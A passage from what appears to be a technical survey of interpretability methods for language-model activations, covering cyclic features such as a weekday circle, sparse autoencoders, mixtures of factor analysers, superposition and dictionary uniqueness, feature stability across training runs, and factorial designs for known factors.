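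Correlation misses this because it measures only straight-line dependence. The coordinates are far from independent, since the second must be 0 whenever the first is 1. Their squares add up to 1, so the squares correlate at −1. Noisy probes weaken this relation, but it is still easy to detect. If the researcher averages the three probes for each coordinate, the squares of the two averages correlate at about −0.38. If the factors were independent, the expected correlation would be zero, and chance would rarely produce a value beyond ±0.06 with 1,000 independent rows. Random data with matched covariance is a suitable null model here.

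A negative correlation between squares doesn't prove that there is a circle. Two independent, uniformly distributed factors also produce a correlation of −0.43 if the researcher's axes are 45 degrees off. Trying a range of rotations can distinguish the two cases, because turning the axes back removes the correlation for independent factors, but no rotation removes it for a circle. A positive correlation more likely means that some rows are extreme on everything. Distance correlation is a more general measure. It is zero only if two variables are independent, so it can also detect shapes that the correlation between squares misses.

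Whether the circle counts as "linear" depends on how the researcher codes the day. A seven-way linear classifier identifies every day correctly, because each day lies furthest out in its own direction. A linear probe for the day's number, from 1 to 7, reaches an R² of 0.66, because the number jumps from 7 back to 1 between Sunday and Monday. Reverse R² is 0.33 when the factor is coded as the day's number, but 1 when it is coded as the number's sine and cosine. Kutluozen and colleagues use sines and cosines for cyclic factors in their benchmark tests, but a researcher has to suspect a cycle before coding it that way.

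The difference also matters for steering, because halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, the activation is only 0.22 from the centre of the circle, where no day lies.

### Sparse autoencoders on curves

Curves of this kind seem to be common. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found them in Llama 3.1 8B for days, years, ages, temperatures and colours. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it. When the researchers moved activations smoothly from the average for one value to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's predictions also changed smoothly.

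A sparse autoencoder can represent such a curve in two main ways. It can *capture* the curve with a small, fixed group of dictionary directions that are all active at every point and together span the space around it. Or it can *tile* the curve, using different directions for different stretches, such as one for each day. Bhalla and colleagues call the extreme case of tiling, where the stretches hardly overlap, *shattering*. In *dilution*, many redundant directions overlap and no compact group accounts for the curve.

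One set of autoencoders was trained on artificial data built from sums of 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals. These autoencoders captured the shapes best when they used about four directions at a time, and did worse with fewer or more. Five other types, trained on Llama's activations, all failed to capture the curves compactly, because they needed far more directions to reconstruct a curve than the curve had dimensions. For calendar years, most of them had some features that tracked the last digit, becoming active every ten years, and others that tracked the decade.

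A researcher who looks at one feature at a time would therefore see a "Wednesday detector" but no week. To find the groups, Bhalla and colleagues recorded only whether each feature was on or off, and fitted a pairwise model:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if feature i is on and −1 if it is off, and hᵢ reflects how often it is on. Given the state of all the other features, the coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if features i and j tend to be on together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Captured curves give positive couplings and shattered ones give strongly negative couplings, so a strong coupling of either sign can indicate that two features belong to the same group.

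Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of how features are related, using the top three features for each of three concepts: colours, days and temperature. The couplings and a simpler measure of how often features are on together separated the concepts best. Ordinary correlations between feature activations and angles between dictionary directions failed to separate them. Factor analysis starts from ordinary correlations, so applying it to the features of a sparse autoencoder would probably miss these groups too. However, the comparison involved only nine features, and Bhalla and colleagues describe grouping features after training as a workaround. Tiling may also help explain why dictionaries differ between training runs.

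### Mixtures of factor analysers

A short enough piece of a curve is nearly straight. Twelve equal straight segments stay within 0.034 of a circle of radius 1. A mixture of factor analysers uses this fact by dividing activation space into regions and fitting a separate factor model in each. For an activation in region k,

x = μₖ + Wₖzₖ + ε

where μₖ is the region's centre, Wₖ holds its own loadings, zₖ holds its factors, and ε is noise with the same variances in every region. The covariance within the region is WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ, as in ordinary factor analysis with uncorrelated factors.

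The model assigns activations to regions by probability. If πₖ is the overall share of activations in region k and N is the normal density, the probability that x belongs to region k is

πₖN(x; μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼN(x; μⱼ, Cⱼ)

where Cₖ is the region's covariance. The nearest centre doesn't always win. Suppose that two equally common regions in a plane have centres four units apart. Region A has a standard deviation of 3 along the line between the centres and 1 across it, and region B has a standard deviation of 1 in both directions. A point on that line, 2.2 from A's centre and 1.8 from B's, belongs to A with a probability of 56%, because A stretches towards it.

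In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted such mixtures to 100 million activations at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each mixture had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten factors per region. Some regions covered a single word in different contexts, and others covered a broad theme such as films. Because rotating the factors within a region doesn't change the fit, the researchers interpret each region's ten-dimensional space as a whole instead of naming individual factors.

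One concept often spans several regions. For each of 670 regions, Shafran and colleagues had a language model judge whether the three nearest regions shared its theme. At least one did for 61% of the regions, and all three did for 20%. Happiness and surprise, for example, had separate regions in a larger neighbourhood of emotions. But the mixture does not relate the factors of one region to those of another, so it can't by itself show that the emotion regions share a single valence factor.

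Shafran and colleagues also tested whether the mixture can locate variables that affect the model's answers. In these causal mediation tests, the researcher replaces the part of an activation thought to encode a variable with the same part from another input, and checks whether the answer changes to match. The four variables were the continent, country and language associated with a place, and the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The table gives accuracy in per cent. DBM learns a mask that selects parts of the activation, and DAS learns a rotation of it. Both use labelled examples to find the variable.

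| Model and variable | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
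| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat the sparse autoencoders on every task, though it had labels to help choose which of its parts to use. When Shafran and colleagues allowed only the regions' centres on Gemma, accuracy hardly changed for continent, language and country, but it fell from 80% to 39% for answer position. Answer position therefore needed the factors within regions, but the gain on the geographical variables seems to come from the regions themselves, so plain clustering might have done about as well on those.

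They also steered the models by moving activations towards the centres of regions. The median score was roughly double that of sparse autoencoder features on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, although one Llama layer was an exception. Prompting still worked better than this steering method.

A later benchmark, *MAXBENCH*, was less favourable to the mixture. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods on concepts with many values, such as animals, countries and days. They drew random points from each method's version of a concept, moved a model's activations towards those points, and had another language model grade the text. The score runs from 0 to 2 and combines relevance, fluency, instruction-following and the variety of values mentioned. On Gemma 3 1B, the mixture averaged 1.40 across the concepts, and a single ordinary factor analysis averaged 1.58. Points scattered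 in all directions around the concept's average activation scored 1.39, so on this small model the mixture's factors added almost nothing beyond the location of that average. Random scatter did much worse on the other models.

For days of the week, Appapogu and colleagues also fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages.

| Method | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
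| Prompting | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |
| Ordinary factor analysis | 1.84 | 1.80 | 1.72 |
| Closed curve | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Mixture of factor analysers | 1.51 | 0.32 | 1.55 |

The comparison puts the mixture at a disadvantage because Appapogu and colleagues trained it on general text and then used only the region most associated with each concept, although Shafran and colleagues had found that concepts often span several. The score of 0.32 may mean that the chosen region was a poor match. The good scores for ordinary factor analysis also don't show that the days form a flat sheet rather than a circle. A plane contains the whole circle, and the benchmark gives higher scores to text that mentions a variety of days, whether or not the points lie on the circle.

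### Testing a curve in advance

None of these methods tests a shape that the researcher fixed beforehand. For the weekday circle, a confirmatory model could set the average reading of indicator i on day k to

mᵢ + aᵢcos(2πk/7) + bᵢsin(2πk/7)

Six indicators and seven days give 42 averages, and the model has 18 parameters, which leaves 24 degrees of freedom. A weaker model that allows the days to lie anywhere in a common plane has 26. Of the 24 degrees of freedom, 8 therefore test the order and spacing of the days, and the other 16 test whether the days lie in a plane.

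The researcher shouldn't use probes trained to output those sines and cosines. If the activations for the seven days form separate clusters in a space of thousands of dimensions, such probes can arrange the days in a circle whatever their real layout. Principal components computed from a separate set of prompts would be safer. The order of the days can also be tested against its own null model, the 360 ways to arrange seven days around a circle, not counting rotations and reflections. If the calendar order fits better than the other 359, p is 1/360, or about 0.003.

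A mixture needs different restrictions because, with thousands of regions, it can fit almost any distribution of activations. The researcher would have to fix the number of regions in advance, or choose it on separate data, and then compare the mixture with a single factor model on held-out replies. A claim about one confidence factor also requires the same loadings in every region, just as measurement invariance requires the same loadings in every group of people. To test this, the researcher could fit one version in which confidence has the same direction in every region and another in which the direction varies. If the second predicts held-out activations much better, "confidence" in replies about cooking and "confidence" in replies about medicine are probably different factors.

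## When there are more factors than dimensions

A feature here means a factor that is zero for most inputs. Under superposition, a representation has more features than dimensions. Each feature may still lie along a straight line, but covariances no longer determine the number of lines or their directions.

### Three rays in a plane

Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

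d₁ = (0, 1), d₂ = (0.87, −0.5), d₃ = (−0.87, −0.5)

Exactly one feature is active for each input. Each is active a third of the time, always with a strength of 1. The activations then average to zero, and their covariance matrix is

⅓(d₁d₁ᵀ + d₂d₂ᵀ + d₃d₃ᵀ) = ½I

The two neurons each have a variance of ½ and are uncorrelated. If all three features vary in strength in the same way, the activations spread out along three rays from the origin, but the covariance matrix changes only by a constant factor.

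PCA finds two equal eigenvalues here, so any pair of perpendicular axes works equally well. With several noisy probes for each neuron, factor analysis would find two uncorrelated factors that the researcher can rotate freely. Activations spread evenly around a circle, or in a round normal cloud, would give the same result. Knowing the three directions beforehand wouldn't help much. If the researcher reads each one with its own probe, every pair of readings correlates at −0.5 and the eigenvalues are 1.5, 1.5 and 0, so the analysis again finds two dimensions.

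Averages of cubes locate the rays, while averages of squares do not. Along an axis at an angle θ from d₁, the average cube of the activations is cos(3θ)/4, which peaks at 0.25 along each of the three features. For a circle or a normal cloud, the average cube is zero in every direction. Standard independent component analysis would still miss one of the three features, because it looks for at most as many components as there are dimensions.

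### Zeros in the factor values

Sparse dictionary learning models an activation as

x ≈ Az

where A has one column, or direction, per feature and z holds the features' strengths. This looks like the factor model, with A in place of the loadings and z in place of the factors, but A may have more columns than rows. The fixed zero loadings of confirmatory factor analysis are the same for every row of data. In dictionary learning the zeros are in z. They differ from row to row, and the method has to find them.

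Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, give the example of a model that must predict the word "burglary" after reading about a muddy footprint and a broken window. Its activation might be a weighted sum of two directions, one for each clue. They require the weights to be non-negative because the opposite of a feature's direction would often represent something unrelated.

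Assuming sparsity is more reasonable for some factors than others. It suits a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which is absent from nearly all text. Politeness probably varies a little in almost every reply, so a sparse model might split it into several features even if it is a single factor.

A sparse autoencoder estimates both A and z. It computes

z = σ(Wₑx + bₑ) and x̂ = W_d z + b_d

The encoder Wₑ computes one weighted sum of the activation for each feature, and the function σ sets most of these sums to zero. In the common TopK type, σ keeps only the k largest. The decoder W_d holds the learned directions, and training adjusts all the weights to make the reconstruction x̂ close to x. For the three rays, an encoder that uses d₁, d₂ and d₃ as its weights outputs 1, −0.5 and −0.5 when the first feature is active. Setting the negative values to zero gives the correct feature values, 1,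 0 and 0.

This stops working when the features are active together. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, use the same three directions with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The encoder now returns 0.3, 0 and 0, so two of the features are lost. Part of this loss is unavoidable because the three directions add up to zero. Strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 therefore produce the same activation, and no method could tell the two cases apart. But the encoder also fails to find this simpler answer, which would reconstruct the activation perfectly. Cui and colleagues prove that their simplified autoencoder recovers all the features in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every input has at most one active feature.

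### When the dictionary is unique

If two different codes with at most k active features give the same activation, their difference is a code with at most 2k non-zero entries that A turns into zero. This can't happen if every set of 2k columns of A is linearly independent. The *spark* of A is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of columns, so the condition is

spark(A) > 2k

The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) gives the equivalent theorem that a code with fewer than spark(A)/2 active features is the unique sparsest code. The three rays have a spark of 3, so the theorem covers codes with one active feature but not two.

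This makes z unique when A is known. To make A unique as well, the data must contain enough combinations of features. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves that k + 1 random activations for each possible set of k features are almost certain to determine A, up to the order and scale of its columns. That is six activations for the three rays, and more than 10⁸⁰ for 4,096 features with 32 active at a time.

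This number is sufficient but not necessary. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, show that some or all of the directions can be recovered from noisy data with far fewer combinations, and even when the researcher has overestimated the size of the dictionary or the spark condition fails. The combinations must still vary, because no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate two features that always occur together (see the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

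With noise, linear independence isn't enough, because nearly dependent columns make very different codes almost indistinguishable. The restricted isometry property is a stronger condition, which requires A to roughly preserve the length of every sparse code. Checking every set of columns is infeasible for a large dictionary, so *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) requires this only for combinations of columns that occur in the data. The paper proves that two autoencoders that meet this and the other conditions below will learn nearly the same directions and codes.

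| Condition | In symbols | Can a researcher check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Few features are active at once | z has at most k non-zero entries | Not directly, since k is a setting of the autoencoder and the network's own value is unknown |
| Directions active together are distinct | (1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖² | Approximately, for the learned dictionary |
| Features occur in varied combinations | Any two features sometimes occur apart, and some pairs of inputs share only one feature | Partly, by counting combinations in the learned codes |
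| Reconstruction is accurate | ‖x − Az‖² is small | Yes |

Nelson and colleagues measure how distinct a set of s directions is with a quantity equal to (s − 1) times their average squared cosine. Eighty random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.10. An ordinary TopK autoencoder on Pythia-160M, with 40 active features, scored 0.18, so candidate directions for explaining the same activation overlap more than random ones. The autoencoder also left about 17% of the squared length of its activations unexplained, so it did not meet the requirement of accurate reconstruction either.

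All of this assumes that the activation is a linear mixture of features. Zhou and Klindt (*Complete or Sparse*, 2026) show that training can produce such a mixture. They consider a classifier whose correct labels depend on sparse features through a smaller set of weighted sums. If those sums satisfy the spark condition and the layer has at least as many dimensions as there are independent sums, the part of the activation that affects the output also satisfies the condition. If the layer has fewer dimensions, the best activation is generally a nonlinear function of the features, so a linear dictionary is the wrong model.

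### Where encoders fall short

Even when the features are recoverable in principle, a trained autoencoder may miss them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested several types on artificial activations with 100 dimensions and 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. Three types explained 67–73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. The TopK type recovered nearly all of them in one setting. Encoding is hard here because random directions in 100 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.1. If all active features have a strength of 1, the other 19 add noise of about 0.44 to each active feature's reading, which should be 1.

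An autoencoder can have a good dictionary and still produce bad codes. For example, a dictionary might contain four directions in a plane, at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees. An activation at 45 degrees can be a sum of the directions at 0 and 90 degrees or of those at 30 and 60, so two autoencoders with this same dictionary could explain it with no features in common. Nelson and colleagues prove that dictionaries with this problem exist in general, and they tested agreement between training runs separately for dictionaries and for codes.

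On artificial data, different runs of one type of autoencoder learned similar dictionaries, with an average cosine of 0.94 between matched directions. But two runs agreed on only about 26 of the 40 active features for a typical input. Keeping the dictionaries and replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best code raised agreement to about 38. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) also found that recomputing the codes for each sample, with the dictionary fixed, recovered the true strengths better.

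Nelson and colleagues then built an encoder that refines its code in five steps, which made agreement on artificial data almost perfect. On Pythia-160M, it reduced the reconstruction error but also lowered agreement, from about 28 of the 40 active features to about 22. A remedy that works on artificial data may therefore not work on a real network. Nelson and colleagues suspect that agreement fell because training gets stuck in different solutions.

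### Predictions from a structural claim

The theory so far covers what an ideal method could recover. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) predicts what real autoencoders should show if a network has a fixed set of features, which the paper calls atoms. Each prediction follows from a stated postulate, which makes the paper a good example of how to test structural claims.

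The postulate is that every activation equals Az exactly, where z has at most K nonzero entries, all positive, and the columns of A are directions that satisfy one half of the restricted isometry property. If inputs cover every combination of K directions richly enough, no other dictionary can describe all the activations with fewer active features. A dictionary with fewer directions can describe them all only if it sometimes needs at least twice as many active features. For example, merging "tree" and "pavement" into one direction means that one active feature is enough when the two occur together. But a tree by itself then needs two active features, the merged direction and another to cancel the pavement.

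Real autoencoders are probably much smaller than the full set of atoms and are trained on particular texts. The recovery principle covers this case. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. A dictionary with m directions then approximately recovers every atom for which

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant. The training must come close to the best possible reconstruction, the number of active features must be right, and each atom must sometimes occur without each other atom. In short, common atoms are recovered before rare ones. Peng and colleagues derive three predictions:

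1. Many features in a small dictionary also appear in every larger one.
2. Dictionaries trained on different texts share the features that are common in both.
3. A large enough dictionary contains broad features as well as the narrower ones within them.

They tested these on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, Nemotron and one from Google's Gemini family, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7. In the 4,096-direction dictionaries, 73% of Gemini's directions and 69% of Nemotron's had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Between dictionaries trained on different data sets, 26–59% of directions matched, while for principal components the share was at most 15% and usually about zero.

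These results favour the theory, but the tests were not very severe. The predictions don't define "many" numerically, and the theorem doesn't give a useful number. If the share of inputs falls as 1/i², T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, so even with C equal to 1, a dictionary of 4,096 directions is guaranteed to recover only the 64 most common atoms. Peng and colleagues found that autoencoders in simulations recovered far more than the theorem guarantees. The 70% figure is therefore consistent with the theory, but 30% might have been too.

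Principal components are also an easy baseline to beat. When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, as with the three rays, a small change in the data can rotate the components by any angle, even if the plane they span stays the same. The comparison shows that similar data don't automatically produce similar directions. A harder baseline would be autoencoders trained on random data with the same covariances, which would show how much agreement the method produces when there are no sparse features to find.

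### Feature splitting

The prediction about broad features addresses a well-known puzzle. A broad feature in a small dictionary often seems to split into narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which suggests that the features depend on the dictionary size the researcher chose. Peng and colleagues attribute this splitting to mixtures of atoms, which they call molecules.

Suppose a network has atoms for "pet", "dog" and "cat", where "pet" is active whenever either of the others is. A dictionary with room for one direction learns mostly "pet". With room for two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", because each input then needs one active feature instead of two, and no single feature is active for all pets. With room for three, it can learn the atoms separately, so it again has a feature that is active for all pets.

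Something similar happened with a Gemini feature for the initial letter *a*. For each two-letter beginning, the table shows the share of inputs on which the broad feature was active.

| Size of dictionary | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

In the 2,048-direction dictionary, *ab*, *ap* and *as* each had their own feature, mixed with some of the direction for *a*. Across letters, cities and biological species, the two largest dictionaries were on average best at recovering both broad and narrow categories. However, the temporary loss of the broad feature disappeared when the smaller dictionaries were allowed as many active features as the largest ones. Splitting may therefore result mainly from setting k, the limit on active features, too low.

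The theory is also weaker for nested features. Suppose "dog" is never active without "pet". Subtracting some of the "pet" direction from the "dog" direction, and increasing the strength of "pet" to compensate, leaves every activation unchanged. The activations then determine only which inputs each feature is active on, so a researcher who compares directions may miss a real match.

### Agreement between training runs

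Other researchers have changed only the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's initial weights. According to Lim and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B trained this way shared only about 30% of their features. This seems to contradict the atomic theory, but later studies have had mixed results.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones and mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them hardly affected the reconstruction.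 About 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens of training.

The unstable features still had structure in common across runs. A classifier trained to recognise their directions in one run worked almost as well in another, and the main directions they spanned in one run also accounted for much of their variation in others. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different runs often produce different axes within the same subspace, much as a researcher can rotate factors within a plane. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in one plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The spark condition explains this difference, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent.

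The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear-cut than the artificial case. The unstable features had an effective rank of about 60% of the layer's dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Subspaces that large overlap a lot by chance, because a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions captures, on average, 60% of the squared length of any vector. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that rotation within a subspace may not explain every unstable feature.

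In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) varied the number of active features. They trained three runs at each setting on Pythia-70M, a model with 512 dimensions, and called a feature stable if it had a match in both other runs.

| Active features, k | Stable features | Features in regular use |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64% | 97% |
| 128 | 56% | 89% |
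| 256 | 3% | 21% |

At k = 256, most features were rarely active, and only about 16% of the regularly active ones were stable. This drop in stability is unsurprising given the uniqueness conditions. With 256 active features, 2k equals the number of dimensions, 512, and a dictionary with more than 512 features can't have a spark above 513. Sets of 2k random directions would score about 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 at the three settings on Nelson and colleagues' overlap measure.

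### Are the results contradictory?

The headline percentages come from different tests. In every row of the table below except the last, the only threshold for a match is a cosine of at least 0.7 between decoder directions.

| Study | What differs between dictionaries | Active features | Matches required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Size | 32 in the smallest, 64–128 in the others | All five larger dictionaries | 69–73% |
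| Peng and colleagues | Training texts | 64 | One other dictionary | 26–59% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Seed | 64 | At least 95% of 95 others | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Seed | 64, 128, 256 | Both others | 64%, 56%, 3% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Seed | 40–320 | Encoder and decoder directions, across three runs | Under 2% |

The number of runs strongly affects whether a feature counts as stable. A feature that reappears in 90% of runs has an 81% chance of passing Lim and colleagues' rule, but only about a 3% chance of passing Gerasimov and colleagues' rule. Gerasimov and Lim also let several features match the same partner, while Peng and colleagues allow each partner only one match. This difference probably has little effect, because Gerasimov and colleagues tried both rules and obtained nearly the same set of matches. Peng and colleagues also searched for matches in dictionaries up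 to 32 times as large, which offer many more candidates.

The training method can matter more than any of these. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, also studied Pythia-70M, with twice as many features as Lim and colleagues. Fewer than 10% of their features had a decoder match above 0.7, and fewer than 2% passed the stricter rule in the table. Adding a small penalty on large weights raised the stricter figure to about 35% of the features still in use. But at k = 40, only 1,699 of 16,384 features were still in use with the penalty, so the number of shared features rose much less, from at most about 330 to about 600. When a percentage counts only the features still in use, it can rise mainly because unstable features have dropped out.

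The threshold of 0.7 is also fairly loose. It allows an angle of 45 degrees, so two directions that both match a third can be perpendicular to each other. Chance won't produce such matches in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and Lim and colleagues found none after rotating one dictionary at random. They also checked that matched features were active on the same tokens, and found a median correlation of 0.90 at k = 64 and k = 128. That is good evidence that most of their matches are real.

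The studies therefore agree more than their titles suggest. With moderate sparsity and a suitable recipe, about half or more of the features recur across runs, and a sizeable minority depend on the run. The recovery principle allows for that minority because it covers only the common atoms. But data from Lim and colleagues give limited support to its emphasis on how common a feature is. They scored predictors of stability on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. How often a feature is active scored 0.61, and how closely other features in its dictionary surround it scored 0.82.

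### Shared bias

A feature that recurs across seeds doesn't depend on the initial weights, and if it also recurs across data sets, it doesn't depend on a particular collection of texts either. Even then, the network itself may not use that direction as a unit, because all the dictionaries may contain the same error.

In the pet example, if the three atoms are perpendicular and equally strong, every dictionary with room for two directions should learn "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", whatever the seed. Both directions would be perfectly stable, though neither is an atom. "Pet plus dog" has a cosine of 0.71 with the true "dog" direction, so it would count as a match. Directions that share a component also crowd together, which may partly explain why crowded features are the most stable. Lim and colleagues suggest instead that crowded regions hold important concepts, and both explanations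 could be true.

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports 200 runs on artificial data with nested features. Every autoencoder reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered the full dictionary. The median cosine between a true feature and its closest learned direction was 0.5–0.7, and the codes had about ten times too many active features. All the runs settled into the same kind of wrong solution, though they may have learned different directions.

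Bias in the method can't explain all the agreement on real networks, since most stable features disappeared when Gerasimov and colleagues used an untrained GPT-2. Peng and colleagues looked for agreement between different networks. They compared their largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries by whether features were active on the same texts, because the directions belong to different spaces. About 11,000 of the 131,072 features, or 8%, correlated at 0.7 or more with a feature in the other dictionary. These matches can't come from the quirks of one network. But both dictionaries were trained on the same texts with the same sparsity settings, so they could still share the same mixtures.

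A researcher who wants to rule out shared bias has to change the settings that could cause it. Gerasimov, Lim and their colleagues gave every run the same data in the same order, which probably makes features more likely to match across runs. A stronger test of a claimed "confidence" feature would vary the texts, k and the type of autoencoder, and would require the feature to be active on the same held-out replies each time. The researcher should also run the same procedure on artificial activations with known features and similar sparsity and overlap, including some features that usually occur together. If the procedure produces stable mixtures of those known features, stability on the real network is weak evidence that "confidence" is a single feature.

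## Varying known factors one at a time

Researchers who write the inputs or training data themselves know the factors in advance. They can then study how a network arranges those factors without inferring them from the activations they collected.

### Crossing two factors

Suppose the developer takes a few hundred questions and writes four replies to each, one for every combination of hedged or confident with curt or polite. This is a factorial design. Confidence and politeness can't correlate across these replies, and topic can't explain a difference between versions because all four versions share it. The developer runs the model on the replies and averages the activations for each version. One coordinate of the averages might look like this:

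| | Curt | Polite |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 0 | 2 |
| Confident | 3 | 5 |

The overall mean is 2.5. Confidence adds or subtracts 1.5 and politeness adds or subtracts 1, which reproduces all four values. In general, the average for level i of one factor and level c of the other is

M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

where μ is the overall mean, α and β are the main effects of the two factors, and γ is the interaction, which is whatever the main effects leave over. Here γ is zero, as the factor model requires, because confidence adds 3 to curt and polite replies alike.

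If the 5 becomes a 9, confidence adds 3 to curt replies and 7 to polite ones. The mean is then 3.5, the main effects of confidence and politeness have sizes 2.5 and 2, and the interaction has size 1. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 45, of which confidence accounts for 25, politeness for 16 and the interaction for 4, or 8.9%. For whole activations, the researcher adds up these squares over all coordinates, so the percentage depends on the choice of inner product. An interaction of exactly zero is zero under any choice.

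An interaction can also come from the scale of measurement. The values 1, 2, 3 and 6 have one, but their logarithms don't.

The design has two limits. Four averages span at most three dimensions around their mean, so finding few dimensions among them is not evidence about the network. Two levels of a factor always lie on a straight line, so detecting a curve like the weekday circle requires more than two levels.

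### Words and their classes

*Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied this decomposition to words that occur in two grammatical classes, such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb. The main effects are what "walk" shares across its uses and what verbs share across words. The interaction is whatever is specific to "walk" as a verb.

Each average comes from a limited number of sentences, and the resulting noise can look like an interaction. With 78 words and two classes, pure noise would split almost evenly between the word effect and the interaction. Houghton and colleagues therefore divided the sentences into two halves, decomposed each half separately, and measured a component's size by the dot product of its two estimates. The noise in the two halves is unrelated, so it cancels on average.

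The method was tested on artificial representations with known components. With 24 observations per word and class, its median estimate of a planted 10% interaction was 10.07%. When no interaction was planted, it detected one in about 5% of runs, the intended false positive rate. Raising the variation between contexts to fifty times the variation between words and classes hardly changed these results.

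They then trained small networks on an artificial language with 60 words and four classes. Some networks were linear, and others used ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero. Even when the language had no interaction, the ReLU networks often developed a small one. Its median share was 0.6% in the widest networks, and the method detected it in 45% of runs. Requiring an interaction of exactly zero is therefore too strict for a nonlinear network.

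The interactions in six pretrained language models were much larger. The table gives the range across the models at the deepest layer.

| Classes | Words tested | Word effect | Class effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun or verb | 78 | 66–85% | 5–10% | 10–24% |
| Subject or object | 49 | 83–90% | 4–8% | 5–9% |

These figures are shares of the variation between averages. For single tokens, the particular context accounted for 56–72% of the variation and the interaction for only 2–8%.

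The decomposition makes its components uncorrelated across the table regardless of their directions in activation space, so researchers need to test separately whether those directions overlap. In these models, less than 1% of the word effect's squared length lay along the class direction. For nouns and verbs, 11–24% of the interaction lay in the space spanned by the two main effects, 3.5 to 9.7 times what a random space of that size would capture. Part of the interaction therefore consists of words moving different distances along directions that the main effects already use.

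Houghton and colleagues conclude that the models combine abstract information with information about particular combinations. But a word's noun and verb uses often differ in meaning as well as grammar, as with "book", so a network that encodes meaning correctly should show an interaction. The words also came from natural text, where nouns and verbs occur in different contexts. A control suggests that this difference in context matters little, because the activation at the preceding word linearly predicted only 8–21% of the interaction. The developer's rewritten replies would avoid the context problem, though "polite" may still mean something different in a confident reply.

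### Training data with known parts

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) also controlled the training data in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They combined five hidden processes, each of which produces a symbol at every step, and gave each of the 432 possible combinations of symbols its own arbitrary token. Nothing about an individual token indicates that it has parts.

Three of the parts were copies of the Mess3 process, which has three hidden states and three symbols. At each step, it stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and produces the symbol typical of its state with probability 0.6. The best way to predict the next symbol is to track the probability of each state given the symbols so far. These probabilities, or beliefs, add up to 1, so they vary in only two dimensions and lie in a triangle. The other two parts are a different kind of process, but the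 beliefs about them also vary in two dimensions.

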